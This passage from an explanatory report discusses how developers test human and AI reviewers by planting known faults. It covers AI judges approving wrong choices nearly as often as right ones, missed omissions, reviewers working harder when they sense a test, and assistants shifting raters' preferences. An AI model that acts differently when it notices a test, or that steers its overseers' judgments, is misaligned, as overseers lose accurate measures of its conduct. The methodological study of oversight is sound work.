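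A developer can run a simpler check by asking reviewers to approve or reject labels already known to be right or wrong. Yang and colleagues did this with AI judges on a deliberately difficult set of comparisons. The judges supported 68.8% of the correct initial choices and 68.5% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was almost no evidence that a choice was correct.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

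The kind of faults planted can change a test's result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges were particularly poor at noticing omissions from clinical notes. It contrasts this with a study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is tentative, but a developer who planted only false statements might leave out the faults that human reviewers are most useful for catching.

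When staff invent faults to test reviewers, they tend to choose ones they can imagine noticing, and an AI system given the same task may leave out the kinds it can't recognise. Faults from past incidents are more realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in AI-generated work according to how much oversight the work received. Such records include only the faults that somebody eventually found. They probably understate the faults that both people and AI miss, since these are the least likely to be discovered.

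Planting several faults in one document saves reading time but may change how people search. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for this effect in AI reviewers, using papers with four inserted errors each. The reviewers found a given error 45% of the time when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% of the time when it was clear, a difference that could be due to chance. Because every paper had four errors, the comparison can't show whether an error would have been easier to find on its own.

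Reviewers may also notice they are being tested and read more carefully than usual. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for AI-assisted science that inserts one known error into verified material and compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to look for errors. If reviewers catch far more errors after the explicit request, a test they recognise will overstate their everyday performance. A developer can reduce this problem by planting errors rarely and telling staff that tests happen but not when. It also needs a reliable record of every planted error so that none influences a release decision.

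### Questions without an agreed answer

When a rater chooses between two acceptable replies, there may be no error to miss. Randomly withholding the assistant or swapping it for another still works, because either test can measure whether raters' opinions move towards the assistant's. If raters choose the longer reply 55% of the time alone and 70% of the time with an assistant that favours length, the assistant has shifted their preferences by 15 percentage points, though this can't show whether the new preferences are better.

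A developer can ask a panel to agree on an answer for a disputed transcript and treat that answer as correct. The panel has to work without the AI whose influence the developer wants to measure. Otherwise, the panel may repeat the AI's mistakes, and reviewers who avoided them would be marked wrong.
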